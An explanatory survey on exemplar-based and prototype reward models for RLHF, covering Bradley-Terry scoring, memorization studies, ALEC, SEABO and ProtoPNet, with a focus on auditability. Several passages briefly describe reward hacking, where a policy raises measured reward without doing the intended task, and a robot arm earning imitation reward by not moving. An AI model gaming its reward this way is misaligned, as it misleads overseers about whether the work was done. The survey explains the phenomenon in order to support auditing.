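# Exemplar-based reward models as an auditable alternative to learned scorers

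## Reward models and what auditing one requires

A reward model gives numerical scores to another model's outputs. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other AI systems. People cannot grade every answer a system produces during training, so developers collect human judgments on a sample of answers, train a reward model to imitate those judgments, and use it to grade the rest. Training pushes the model being scored, called the policy, towards outputs that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

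A typical reward model returns a score without a reason. An exemplar-based reward model computes its score from exemplars, which are stored cases that a person can read, each with a human verdict attached. The hope is that someone who doubts a score can look up the cases behind it and dispute or remove any of them. Researchers have built few reward models this way, and much of the evidence on whether this works comes from image classifiers and content moderation, so the kind of system studied matters when interpreting each finding.

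### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts from preference pairs. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and tens of thousands of such choices make up a dataset. To turn choices into scores, developers rely on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard derivation. Every response has a hidden strength p, which must be positive, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing p as e^r, so that the score r can be any number at all, and dividing through gives the Bradley-Terry model in its usual form:

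P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2.0 means very little on its own because it has no unit and no natural zero.

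Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The loss is 0.20 if the person in the example picked A and 1.70 if they picked B, in which case the weights change much more. The loss never reaches zero. Widening the gap from 1.5 to 4 on a pair the model already has right still cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.02, so training can keep lowering the total loss by widening the gaps on easy pairs.

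The scorer is a converted language model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. Normally, a last layer uses the final hidden state to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear one that has a single output. The new layer multiplies each entry of the last token's final hidden state by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant: r = w · h + b, where r is the score, w the vector of weights, h the hidden state and b the constant.

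Developers use the finished scorer in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, over and over. Left alone, this loop can carry the policy far from the sort of text on which the reward model learned its scores. So developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract a penalty for drift:

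training signal = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that response, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the frozen copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that copy. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is why people often call this a "KL penalty". The penalty restrains but does not rule out reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

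Some developers instead prompt a general language model to act as a judge. The judge compares two responses, writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict. Lambert notes that such judges tend to score lower than conventional reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The explanation may also be less useful to an auditor than it looks. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, but a judge's explanation can sound plausible even if it had little to do with the verdict.

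### Why the score is opaque

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, describes a reward as "a compressed decision that hides how it was earned". It recommends logging everything the policy writes and reviewing its behaviour directly, since a gamed reward goes up and so looks like success. This is sensible advice, but it covers only the policy and leaves the scorer unexamined.

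A reward model's last step is a weighted sum, and each layer of the language model adds its own contribution to the hidden state, so the score splits exactly into one term per component. An auditor can therefore read off which components contributed most. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) checked these readings by swapping a component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measuring how far the score moved. Across about 695 preference pairs on each of two open reward models, the ranking of components by contribution did not agree with the ranking by measured effect. The average rank correlation was −0.256 on one model and −0.027 on the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The size of a component's term was therefore no guide to how much changing that component would move the score. Nadaf suggests that this is because other pathways compensate when one component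 changes.

Another approach asks a language model to explain in words why a reward model scored one response above another, without examining the reward model's internals. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations by editing the responses. If the explanation is "it gives a concrete example", then adding an example to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing the example from the higher-scoring one should lower it. Explanations from GPT-4o passed both checks only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. A smaller explainer trained on the results of these checks reached 38% to 48%. Some failures may occur because the edits changed more than the intended feature, but an auditor would still be relying on explanations that fail the test more often than they pass it.

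A reward model's score can hide a good deal about how the model judges responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) took ten open reward models and scored every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models with similar training ranked the answers very differently. Common tokens scored too high, changing the framing of the question shifted the rankings, and references to some identity groups ranked near the bottom. These patterns would not be apparent from one score, or even a hundred. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that changing surface features such as formatting and tone, while keeping the content the same, could flip a reward model's preference. Its standard Bradley-Terry model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B,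 got 91.3% of the easy items right on a benchmark called RM-Bench. On the hard items, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality, it got 41.3% right, below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses.

### What a reward model keeps from its training data

An auditor might instead ask which human choices a reward model memorizes. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) answers this with a measure called counterfactual memorization. For a given preference pair, it is the average probability that reward models assign to the person's actual choice when the pair was in their training data, minus the average when it was not. If those averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the pair needed hardly any memorizing, because the models could work it out from other pairs. With averages of 0.95 and 0.30, the models get the pair right only if they have seen it.

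Measuring this takes many reward models, so the team trained 25 on each of two datasets. Each model was trained on a different random subset, and each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. The team split the data by user so that no person's choices appeared on both sides of a split. The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The second, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs in English. A single language model wrote all of its responses, and people picked the best of four. The reward models were small, with one billion parameters, and not very good. They matched people's preferences on 63% of PRISM pairs and 69% of COMMUNITY pairs.

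To find out what drove memorization, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They trained a small network to predict the memorization figures from these features and calculated how much each contributed to the predictions.

A strong human preference for one response was among the best predictors that the models would memorize a pair, yet it did little to help them with the same pair when they had not seen it in training. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for such obvious cases and memorize the close calls. The Bradley-Terry loss is a likely explanation, because widening the score gap on an easy pair always lowers the loss. The loss used for PRISM also required wider gaps for stronger preferences, which might have produced the pattern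 by itself, but the pattern also appeared in the COMMUNITY models, which had no such term.

The scorers also memorized accidents of how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written the response, which the scorers were not told and evidently inferred from style. They favoured the models that people usually favoured, and when such a model lost a comparison, they tended to predict the loss only if they had trained on that comparison. In COMMUNITY, the scorers did notably worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users differed from the others in that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment; the team found no difference in their English or their topics.

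The scorers applied crude rules to pairs they had not seen, scoring longer responses and responses that complied with the request higher. They had to learn one by one the exceptions where people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, and these did not carry over to new pairs. A policy in training produces only new outputs, so the scorers apply the crude rules to them.

These results are associations, and the features explained only 39% and 33% of the variation in memorization on the two datasets. The estimates are also noisy, with five held-out runs per pair. To study memorization, the team trained for three passes over the data. Lambert gives one pass as the usual practice, so an ordinary reward model probably memorizes less than these did. A smaller repeat with a three-billion-parameter scorer gave similar results, but it is unknown whether they hold for far larger models.

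Finding a statistical pattern across thousands of pairs took 25 training runs per dataset, and an auditor still cannot use that pattern to identify the pairs behind any one score. Training mixes the human verdicts together in the scorer's weights, so no one can look up an individual verdict there. Other methods try to recover training examples from an ordinary scorer one score at a time.

### Reasoning from cases

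*The Bayesian Case Model* (2015) traces exemplar-based modelling, which keeps cases whole, to the beginnings of artificial intelligence. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new item by the labels of the most similar stored items, dates from 1951. In the 1980s researchers developed case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem using known solutions to similar past ones. This approach suited law, and in 1987 Kevin Ashley built a program that argued trade secret disputes from earlier cases.

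The modern argument for such designs comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019). Rudin criticizes the practice of training an opaque model and then adding a second model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first perfectly, because if it did, the first would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Even full agreement would not show that the explanation describes how the model works, since two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model that used race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors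 like age and criminal record, which correlate with race, and that the journalists could not rule this out with their model. Rudin recommends building a model whose own computation a person can follow.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and points out that a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. More generally, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. These arguments are most convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something, as Rudin says, but a chatbot's response has no such columns.

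For data like that, Rudin turns to case-based reasoning, using image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the weighted similarities. Rudin writes that the explanations from these networks "are the actual computations of the model" and that the networks are nearly as accurate as the ones they came from. For reward models, both claims would have to hold for judgments about text as well as for pictures of birds. Rudin also argues that if a transparent score measures the right thing, people who try to game it will have to improve. But a reward model is a proxy for human judgment, so this argument holds only to the extent that the proxy is accurate.

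### The four parts of an exemplar-based scorer

An exemplar-based scorer has four parts. The case store is the collection of all the exemplars it can use. The encoder is a neural network that turns a text or image into a vector called an embedding. The similarity measure takes two embeddings and returns a number for how alike they are. The fourth part is a rule that combines the verdicts of the similar cases into a score, for instance by averaging them with more weight on the closer ones.

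Suppose the policy has told a user to take a double dose of medicine after missing one. The scorer finds three stored cases, whose similarities to this one are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Human reviewers marked the response in the first case acceptable (1) and the responses in the other two unacceptable (0). The average of these labels, weighted by similarity, is 0.9 / 2.0, or 0.45.

Only the case store, which holds questions, responses and verdicts, can be read directly. The averaging rule is simple arithmetic and the similarity measure may be a one-line formula, but both depend on the encoder's output, and the encoder is typically the same kind of deep network that made the ordinary reward model opaque. Training the similarity measure instead does not solve this problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, points out that learning a distance measure is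 mathematically the same as learning an encoder and using ordinary distance on its output.

How much this matters depends on what a person can check. The survey suggests that with images, someone who cannot follow the encoder may still be able to see that it has picked out the bird's head. With text, a reader cannot see at a glance what the encoder has picked out. It may place two answers about medicine close together because they make the same mistake or because both are long and full of bullet points. If the encoder comes from a reward model with the tendencies that Verhoeven and colleagues found, the second reason is a real possibility. Readable cases do not remove such a shortcut, though they may make it easier to spot.

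### Inspect, edit, contest

"Auditable" can mean several things, and a scorer may manage one of them and fail another. Three tests separate them.

A scorer passes the inspect test if the cases it shows are the ones that produced the score. In the example, it must show all three cases and their weights. Showing only the closest case would fail the test, because that case has a favourable verdict and the other two brought the score below one half. Searching for similar cases after some other mechanism had set the score would also fail. However relevant those cases looked, they would be the kind of explanation Rudin objects to.

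The edit test checks whether changing a case changes the scores that it ought to change, and few others. Suppose a pharmacist finds that the second verdict was a clerical error and corrects it from 0 to 1. The score rises from 0.45 to 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75, with no retraining. The scores of all other responses that draw on the case change too, and the test is whether those responses share the feature that the pharmacist had in mind. Correcting a preference pair in an ordinary reward model requires retraining, with no guarantee that the right scores will change. Editing exemplars can also have unintended effects. For image classifiers built on a small set of learned examples, *Interpretable Machine Learning* warns that deleting bad examples can bias the model towards classes with more examples left, and lists replacing them without retraining as an unsolved problem.

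To pass the contest test, a scorer must let an affected person or an overseer argue that a case does not apply, and get a ruling. Software alone is not enough, because somebody needs the authority to rule, and the scorer must use the ruling when it computes the score. Contesting a case also differs from editing the store. Suppose the third case concerned a child, and the user in the example is an adult. The verdict on the child's case was correct and should stay in the store for the next time a parent asks. The objector wants a ruling that the case does not apply to this response.

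## Scoring an output by its nearest stored examples

A nearest-neighbour scorer uses the weighted average from the medicine example and needs no training on the verdicts. It embeds the new output together with its prompt, finds the k exemplars whose embeddings are closest, and computes

score = (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

Here v is a case's verdict and s is its similarity to the new output. A common choice for s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

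Suppose k is 3 and the verdicts are ratings that can fall below zero:

| Case | Verdict | Similarity | Verdict × similarity | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 | +0.78 |
| B | +1.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.35 |
| C | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.39 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |

The score is 1.7 / 2.3, or about 0.74, and the shares add up to it exactly. Each share comes from a stored example that a person can read, unlike the terms of an ordinary reward model's score.

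Because the method divides by the total similarity, similarities of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.06 would also give 0.74. An output that resembles nothing in the store therefore gets a score that looks just as well supported, so an auditor needs to see the similarities as well as the score.

### Getting verdicts out of comparisons

The formula requires a numerical score for every stored example, but most preference data doesn't include one. A preference pair shows which response was preferred, but both may have been excellent or both dreadful.

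The most direct solution is to ask people for absolute ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these as one kind of data a preference dataset may hold, and PRISM's 1-to-100 scores are an example. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that people often find comparisons easier and make them more reliably.

Another option is to fit a score to each response from the comparisons. This works well for ranking chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a public leaderboard with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each chatbot. Recovering N scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 10,000 responses that is very roughly 90,000, but a typical preference dataset of that size has only 5,000,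 because each response appears in one pair. With a single comparison, the Bradley-Terry fit has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows.

More comparisons would not fully solve the problem. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant, so averaging a 2.0 from a medical question with a 1.0 from a poem request is meaningless. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing responses to different prompts, which would put the scores on a common scale. Developers cope with the shortage of comparisons by predicting each score from the response's embedding, so that similar responses share information. The predictor is then an ordinary learned reward model, and a case store filled this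 way would hold the model's outputs instead of human verdicts.

A case store could also keep each comparison whole and take a vote. For each stored pair, the scorer would subtract the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. Given two new responses, A and B, it would find the stored pairs whose differences are most similar to A minus B or to B minus A. If five of the seven closest pairs favour A, the estimated chance that a person prefers A is 5/7, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(5/2), or about 0.92. Each vote would be a choice that a person made. However, a vote ranks two responses without giving either its own score, so for reinforcement learning the developer would have to compare every response with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt.

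### ALEC: a memory of reward-model scores

*Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes ALEC, a system that takes its stored scores from an existing reward model. ALEC is meant for developers who can make only 1,000 calls to that model. It stores the results of those calls and estimates all other scores from the nearest stored examples. It steers the policy during generation without changing the policy's weights.

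At each step the policy proposes 15 continuations of up to 256 tokens each (40 in a second set of runs). ALEC embeds the prompt and the text so far with each continuation added, estimates a value for each, and keeps the best. This requires values for unfinished texts, which the reward model does not supply. ALEC therefore lets the policy finish a response, obtains one score for the whole response, and multiplies it by 0.9 for each step back from the end. A response written in three steps with a final score of 2.0 adds three entries to the memory, with values of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.62.

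To read the memory, ALEC uses the weighted average above with k set to 5, unless the exact text is already stored. Writing to the memory is more unusual, because a new entry also changes old ones. Stored neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 move towards the new value:

revised value = old value + 0.5 × (new value − old value) × (neighbour's share of the total similarity)

If an entry has a value of 1.0 and a quarter of the total similarity, a new value of −1.0 lowers it to 1.0 + 0.5 × (−2.0) × 0.25, or 0.75. Early entries affect later estimates, so the estimates depend on the order in which entries are written. ALEC picks prompts whose estimated value is high and whose neighbours' values conflict.

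If the gap between the estimates for the two best continuations is no more than a tenth of the standard deviation of all the estimates, ALEC ignores the memory and falls back on the policy's most probable continuation. This check depends only on how far apart the estimates are, so continuations that are all far from anything in the memory can still pass it. Raising the threshold from a tenth to a half changed the results by only 0.2 percentage points.

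Do and colleagues tested ALEC on three tasks: giving harmless replies, giving helpful replies and summarizing Reddit posts. The win rate is the percentage of test prompts on which the reward model scored ALEC's response above the base model's own. These are the results for continuations of up to 256 tokens:

| Base model | Harmless | Helpful | Summaries | Average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
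| Llama-2-7B-chat | 60.9 | 61.6 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 52.2 (ARGS) |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.4 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 59.8 | 50.9 (DPO) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.9 | 51.9 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 50.6 (DPO) |

The competing methods had the same budget of 1,000 scored examples as ALEC. ARGS, FUDGE and Controlled Decoding train a scorer and use it to steer the policy's output, while DPO retrains the policy itself on preference pairs. ALEC had the best average on every base model, and the shorter continuations gave similar averages. Controlled Decoding did better than ALEC on Vicuna's summaries, reaching 59.9%.

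Do and colleagues used the same reward models to fill the memory and to determine the wins, and these models agree with human choices only 72% to 74% of the time. As a separate check, the researchers had Command-R+, a large language model, compare ALEC's responses with those of three other methods, using Llama-2 and 200 prompts per task. ALEC won more often than it lost in all nine comparisons. The margins on harmlessness were slim, with 12% wins, 9% losses and 79% draws against FUDGE.

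Two other results suggest that the memory captures less than the win rates imply. The first is a best-of-N comparison on Vicuna. When the real reward model scored every candidate, the selected outputs beat the base model on 86% to 88% of prompts on all three tasks, compared with 73%, 54% and 52% for ALEC. ALEC's memory was a fairly good substitute for the reward model on harmlessness but a very poor one on the other two tasks.

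The second result comes from a test that replaced the nearest entries with the farthest ones. On Llama-2, ALEC still beat the base model on 56% to 57% of helpfulness prompts, compared with 62% when it used the nearest entries. About half of the gain therefore did not depend on finding similar cases. Part of that half may come from the fallback, but Do and colleagues don't report how well the fallback performs on its own. An auditor who took the five nearest entries as the explanation for ALEC's success would be partly wrong.

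### What an auditor could read in ALEC's memory

As built, the memory holds only embeddings and numbers, so there are no examples to read. Storing the text beside each embedding would easily fix this. The memory takes up only about 85 megabytes even with 10,000 samples.

The scores attached to the stored examples are harder to audit. Each starts as the output of a reward model, so an auditor who traces a new score back to its neighbours must still work out why the reward model scored those as it did. If a stored example is an unfinished text, its score also depends on the rest of the response, which the example doesn't include. A harmless opening can therefore have a low score because the response went wrong three paragraphs later.

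Later writes change the stored scores. The entry that fell from 1.0 to 0.75 no longer matches any score the reward model gave, let alone a verdict a person would defend. An auditor could retrace the changes from a log of every write, but each change depends on which neighbours the memory held at the time.

Removing the revisions would make the memory easier to audit, but they appear to account for much of the system's performance. On the harmlessness task with Llama-2, a version that added entries but never revised them won 53.5% of the time, against 60.9% for the full system. ALEC shows that neighbours can partly stand in for a reward model when scores are scarce. It was not designed for auditing, and its experiments do not test a store of complete responses with fixed human verdicts, which is what an auditor would want.

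### Rewards from expert demonstrations

In robotics and control, the stored cases are usually recordings of an expert doing a task well. These recordings include no bad cases and no verdicts to average, so the reward is how closely the behavior matches the expert's.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, start with a log of a simulated robot's past behaviour, with the rewards removed, and a single expert demonstration. They break both into transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. For every logged transition, their method finds the closest one in the demonstration and computes

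reward = α · exp(−β · d / n)

where d is the distance, n is the number of values that make up an action, and α and β are constants, set to 1 and 0.5 in the main example. An exact copy of the expert earns 1. If n is 3, a distance of 6 earns e⁻¹, or 0.37. Unlike the weighted average, this reward shrinks towards zero as behaviour moves away from every case.

A standard learning algorithm scored a total of 713.3 points on nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping when trained with SEABO's rewards, and 692.4 when trained with the true rewards. SEABO labelled a million transitions in about a minute without a GPU.

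*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) tests a simpler version, where the reward is the negative distance to the closest expert state. With a stronger learning algorithm, this reward produced a total score of 758 on nine locomotion datasets of the same kind, against 796 for the true rewards. The finding that nearest-neighbour rewards beat true rewards may therefore depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. Results also got worse as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, whereas Lyu and colleagues found a slight gain from using ten.

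Those experiments used fixed logs, whereas Dong and colleagues had simulated robot arms learn nine tasks by trial and error. With the plain nearest-neighbour reward, the arms never succeeded. With a rule that compared each moment only with the same stage of the demonstration, they succeeded 46% of the time on average, or 49% with some smoothing. The plain rule ignores how far along the task is, so an arm that never leaves its starting position stays close to the first moments of the demonstration and can collect high rewards. Someone who looked up the nearest case would find no fault in the arithmetic, because the case is a close match, but could object that it is the wrong case for that point in the task. The contest test is about this kind of objection.

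*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) criticizes SEABO for using a fixed distance that ignores time, and instead measures closeness inside a trained network. This adds context but brings back an opaque encoder. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which trains robot hands, keeps the exponential formula and compares each state with the demonstration at the same time step. *PROF* (2025) uses no stored examples and has a language model write the reward as code, which an auditor can also read. Under SEABO's test settings, it matched or beat the imitation methods it was compared with.

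Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose scoring a robot's attempts against camera images of successfully finished tasks, which anyone could check. The robot's existing visual encoder would embed the final image of each attempt, and the reward would decrease as the average squared distance to the k nearest successes increased. They have not tested this reward yet. Their robot arm puts a cube into a container in 28 of 50 attempts, but it learned by imitation alone. They plan to test near misses, such as a cube held above the container, which the encoder might place close to successes.

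### Choices that decide the score

The distance between two robot poses has a physical meaning that the distance between two text answers lacks. The score for a text answer depends on several choices that are not visible in the list of stored examples.

Results can depend on k, the number of neighbours used to score an output. On Vicuna's harmlessness task, ALEC's win rate was 58.9% with one neighbour, 73.4% with five and 65.6% with ten. The headline result uses five, so it may be partly luck. ALEC's summaries barely changed with k, and SEABO gave similar results with one, five or ten neighbours. A larger k also makes a score harder to interpret. With 50 neighbours, the average weight is 2%, so no single example explains much of the score.

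The rule that turns distance into weight can matter more than the cases. If we scale the embeddings in the three-case example from the start of this section to length 1 and set each weight to exp(−d²/0.2), where d is the straight-line distance, the weights become 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02. The score rises from 0.74 to 1.62, even though the cases, their verdicts and their order of closeness haven't changed. The unfavourable case now lowers the score by only about 0.05, instead of 0.39.

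The search method matters too. Large collections often rely on approximate indexes, which find close neighbours quickly but may miss the closest. When Lyu and colleagues replaced SEABO's exact search with a widely used approximate index, the total fell from 713.3 to 386.4.

The encoder limits what any of these choices can achieve. ALEC did worse with embeddings from Llama-2 than with a public sentence encoder, with a win rate of 54.3% on harmlessness instead of 60.9%. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared small reward models trained on fixed embeddings with reward models made from whole language models, using preferences from a larger reward model instead of people. The small models did about as well on harmlessness but worse than a two-billion-parameter language model on helpfulness. This fits ALEC's results on Vicuna, and a likely explanation is that general-purpose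 embeddings capture whether a reply is harmful better than whether it is useful.

Research on routers also suggests that the encoder limits accuracy. A router sends each question to the language model it predicts will answer well. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that nearest neighbours matched or beat more complex trained routers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared nearest-neighbour routers with 11 others and found almost no difference in how well they ranked the models, because all of them were poor at predicting correct answers from fixed embeddings. One check from this work is easy to apply to reward models. Before using a case store, a developer can measure whether cases with nearby embeddings tend to have similar verdicts, since averaging neighbours is pointless if they do not.

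### Cases that are neighbours of almost everything

Embeddings typically have hundreds of dimensions, and in such spaces a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Points near the centre of the data tend to become hubs because they are relatively close to everything. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) traces the research back to a 2010 study that found hubs in many kinds of data. The severity of this effect depends on the encoder. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) compared text encoders on descriptions of piano playing and found strong hubs with several of them and few with one.

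In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) studied the family of encoders that ALEC uses. They listed the ten nearest neighbours of every text in a collection of newsgroup posts, so the average text appeared in ten lists. The collection included 268 blank texts. Ten of these appeared in more than 100 lists each, and 252 appeared in none. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore have used the same few blank texts repeatedly.

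Nielsen and Hansen corrected for hubs by reshaping the embeddings so that every dimension followed the same bell curve, then replacing each distance with an estimate of how likely two texts are to be each other's nearest neighbour. With four ready-made encoders, this cut classification errors on the newsgroup posts by 7% to 9%, for example from 31.8% to 28.9%. It made little difference on two other datasets, where hubs were rarer. The correction also complicates auditing, because the similarity of two texts now depends on the rest of the collection and could change when a case is added.

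These experiments sorted texts by topic and did not involve rewards, but the same geometry would affect a case store. A hub with a mistaken verdict would distort the scores of many unrelated outputs. Some cases might never be among an output's nearest neighbours, and these would have no effect on scores. An auditor could find hubs and unused cases without changing the distances, by scoring a large sample of outputs and counting how often each case is used.

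## Prototype layers in image classifiers and reward models

A large case store is hard to audit because nobody can read all of it. In a model with a prototype layer, the developer trains a small set of reference vectors, called prototypes, together with the encoder, and the model computes every score from the similarities between a new input and those prototypes. An auditor might then have a few hundred items to read instead of a hundred thousand. However, because a prototype is a trained vector rather than a case, an auditor can read it only if the developer ties it to a real example, and designs differ a great deal in how they do this.

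Researchers developed prototype layers on images of birds and cars and later adapted them to classify text. Proto-RM seems to be the only reward model that uses them.

### How ProtoPNet scores a picture

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies bird species from photographs. Its encoder turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors called patch embeddings, one for each region. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as a patch embedding.

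For each prototype, the model measures the squared distance d² to all 49 patches and turns each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. Close matches therefore count much more than distant ones, which count for almost nothing.

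The model then keeps the largest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the prototype's feature appears anywhere in the picture. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and one of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

Finally, a linear layer multiplies all 2,000 similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species. At the start of training, a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of −0.5. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.499 for the head prototype and 4.392 for the wing prototype, so at a weight of 1 these two would add 10.9 to the woodpecker score. The layer has no constant term, so the weighted similarities account for the whole score.

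Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, with the last layer fixed, to reduce

loss = classification error + λ₁ · cluster cost + λ₂ · separation cost

The cluster cost is the squared distance from a training picture's best-matching patch to the nearest prototype of its own species, averaged over all pictures. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with prototypes of other species. Lowering the loss therefore pulls each picture towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from those of other species. Without the separation cost, a prototype for "brown feathers" could match dozens of species.

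The second stage is projection, which ties each prototype to a real picture. In the third, the developers freeze everything except the last layer and refit it with a penalty that pushes negative weights towards zero. The final score then depends mostly on features the bird has rather than features it lacks. *OPAL* (2026) criticizes this multi-stage training as a heavy burden and presents a newer image classifier that needs only one stage.

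### Why projection makes a prototype showable

After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that no photograph produced, so there is nothing to show an auditor. An earlier design used a second network to turn such vectors back into pictures, but Chen and colleagues note that it failed to produce realistic ones from natural photographs. Projection avoids the problem by replacing each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training photographs of its species:

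p ← the z that minimizes ‖z − p‖, among all training patches z of that species

The prototype vector is now the embedding of a real patch, and the model can display the part of the photograph that the prototype matches most strongly. The rectangle is only approximate, because each patch embedding in a deep network can depend on most of the photograph.

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that leaving a prototype where training put it and displaying the nearest training example does not explain the model's reasoning, because that example can be arbitrarily far from the prototype. Under ProtoPNet's formula, if the nearest patch is at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype, its similarity to the prototype is 0.7 out of a possible 9.2, so an auditor would be looking at a picture that barely matches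 the vector it is meant to depict.

Projection can reduce accuracy, since moving a prototype changes every score that uses it. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction survives projection if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is between 14 and 16 points, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions. Some developers have skipped projection because it made their models less accurate. Shifts in scores matter more in a reward model than in a classifier, because a classifier stays correct as long as the right class scores highest, while a policy learns from the size of every reward score.

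### Two later designs

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) uses each channel of the encoder's output as a prototype, instead of prototype vectors. The channel values at each patch add up to 1, and training pushes one towards 1 and the others towards 0, so that each patch belongs to a single prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the picture, and a class score is a weighted sum of presence scores, with weights that are never negative and mostly zero. For a bird photograph, about four prototypes typically count towards the predicted species. To make the prototypes match what people see, the developers first train the encoder without class labels, penalizing it when the same patch gets different prototypes in two altered copies of a picture. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that without vectors there is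 nothing to project. An auditor instead sees the ten patches that score highest on each channel. These usually show the same body part, with an average agreement of 92% for the best version, against 44% for ProtoPNet with an older encoder. The patches only illustrate what the channel responds to, and the score is not computed from them.

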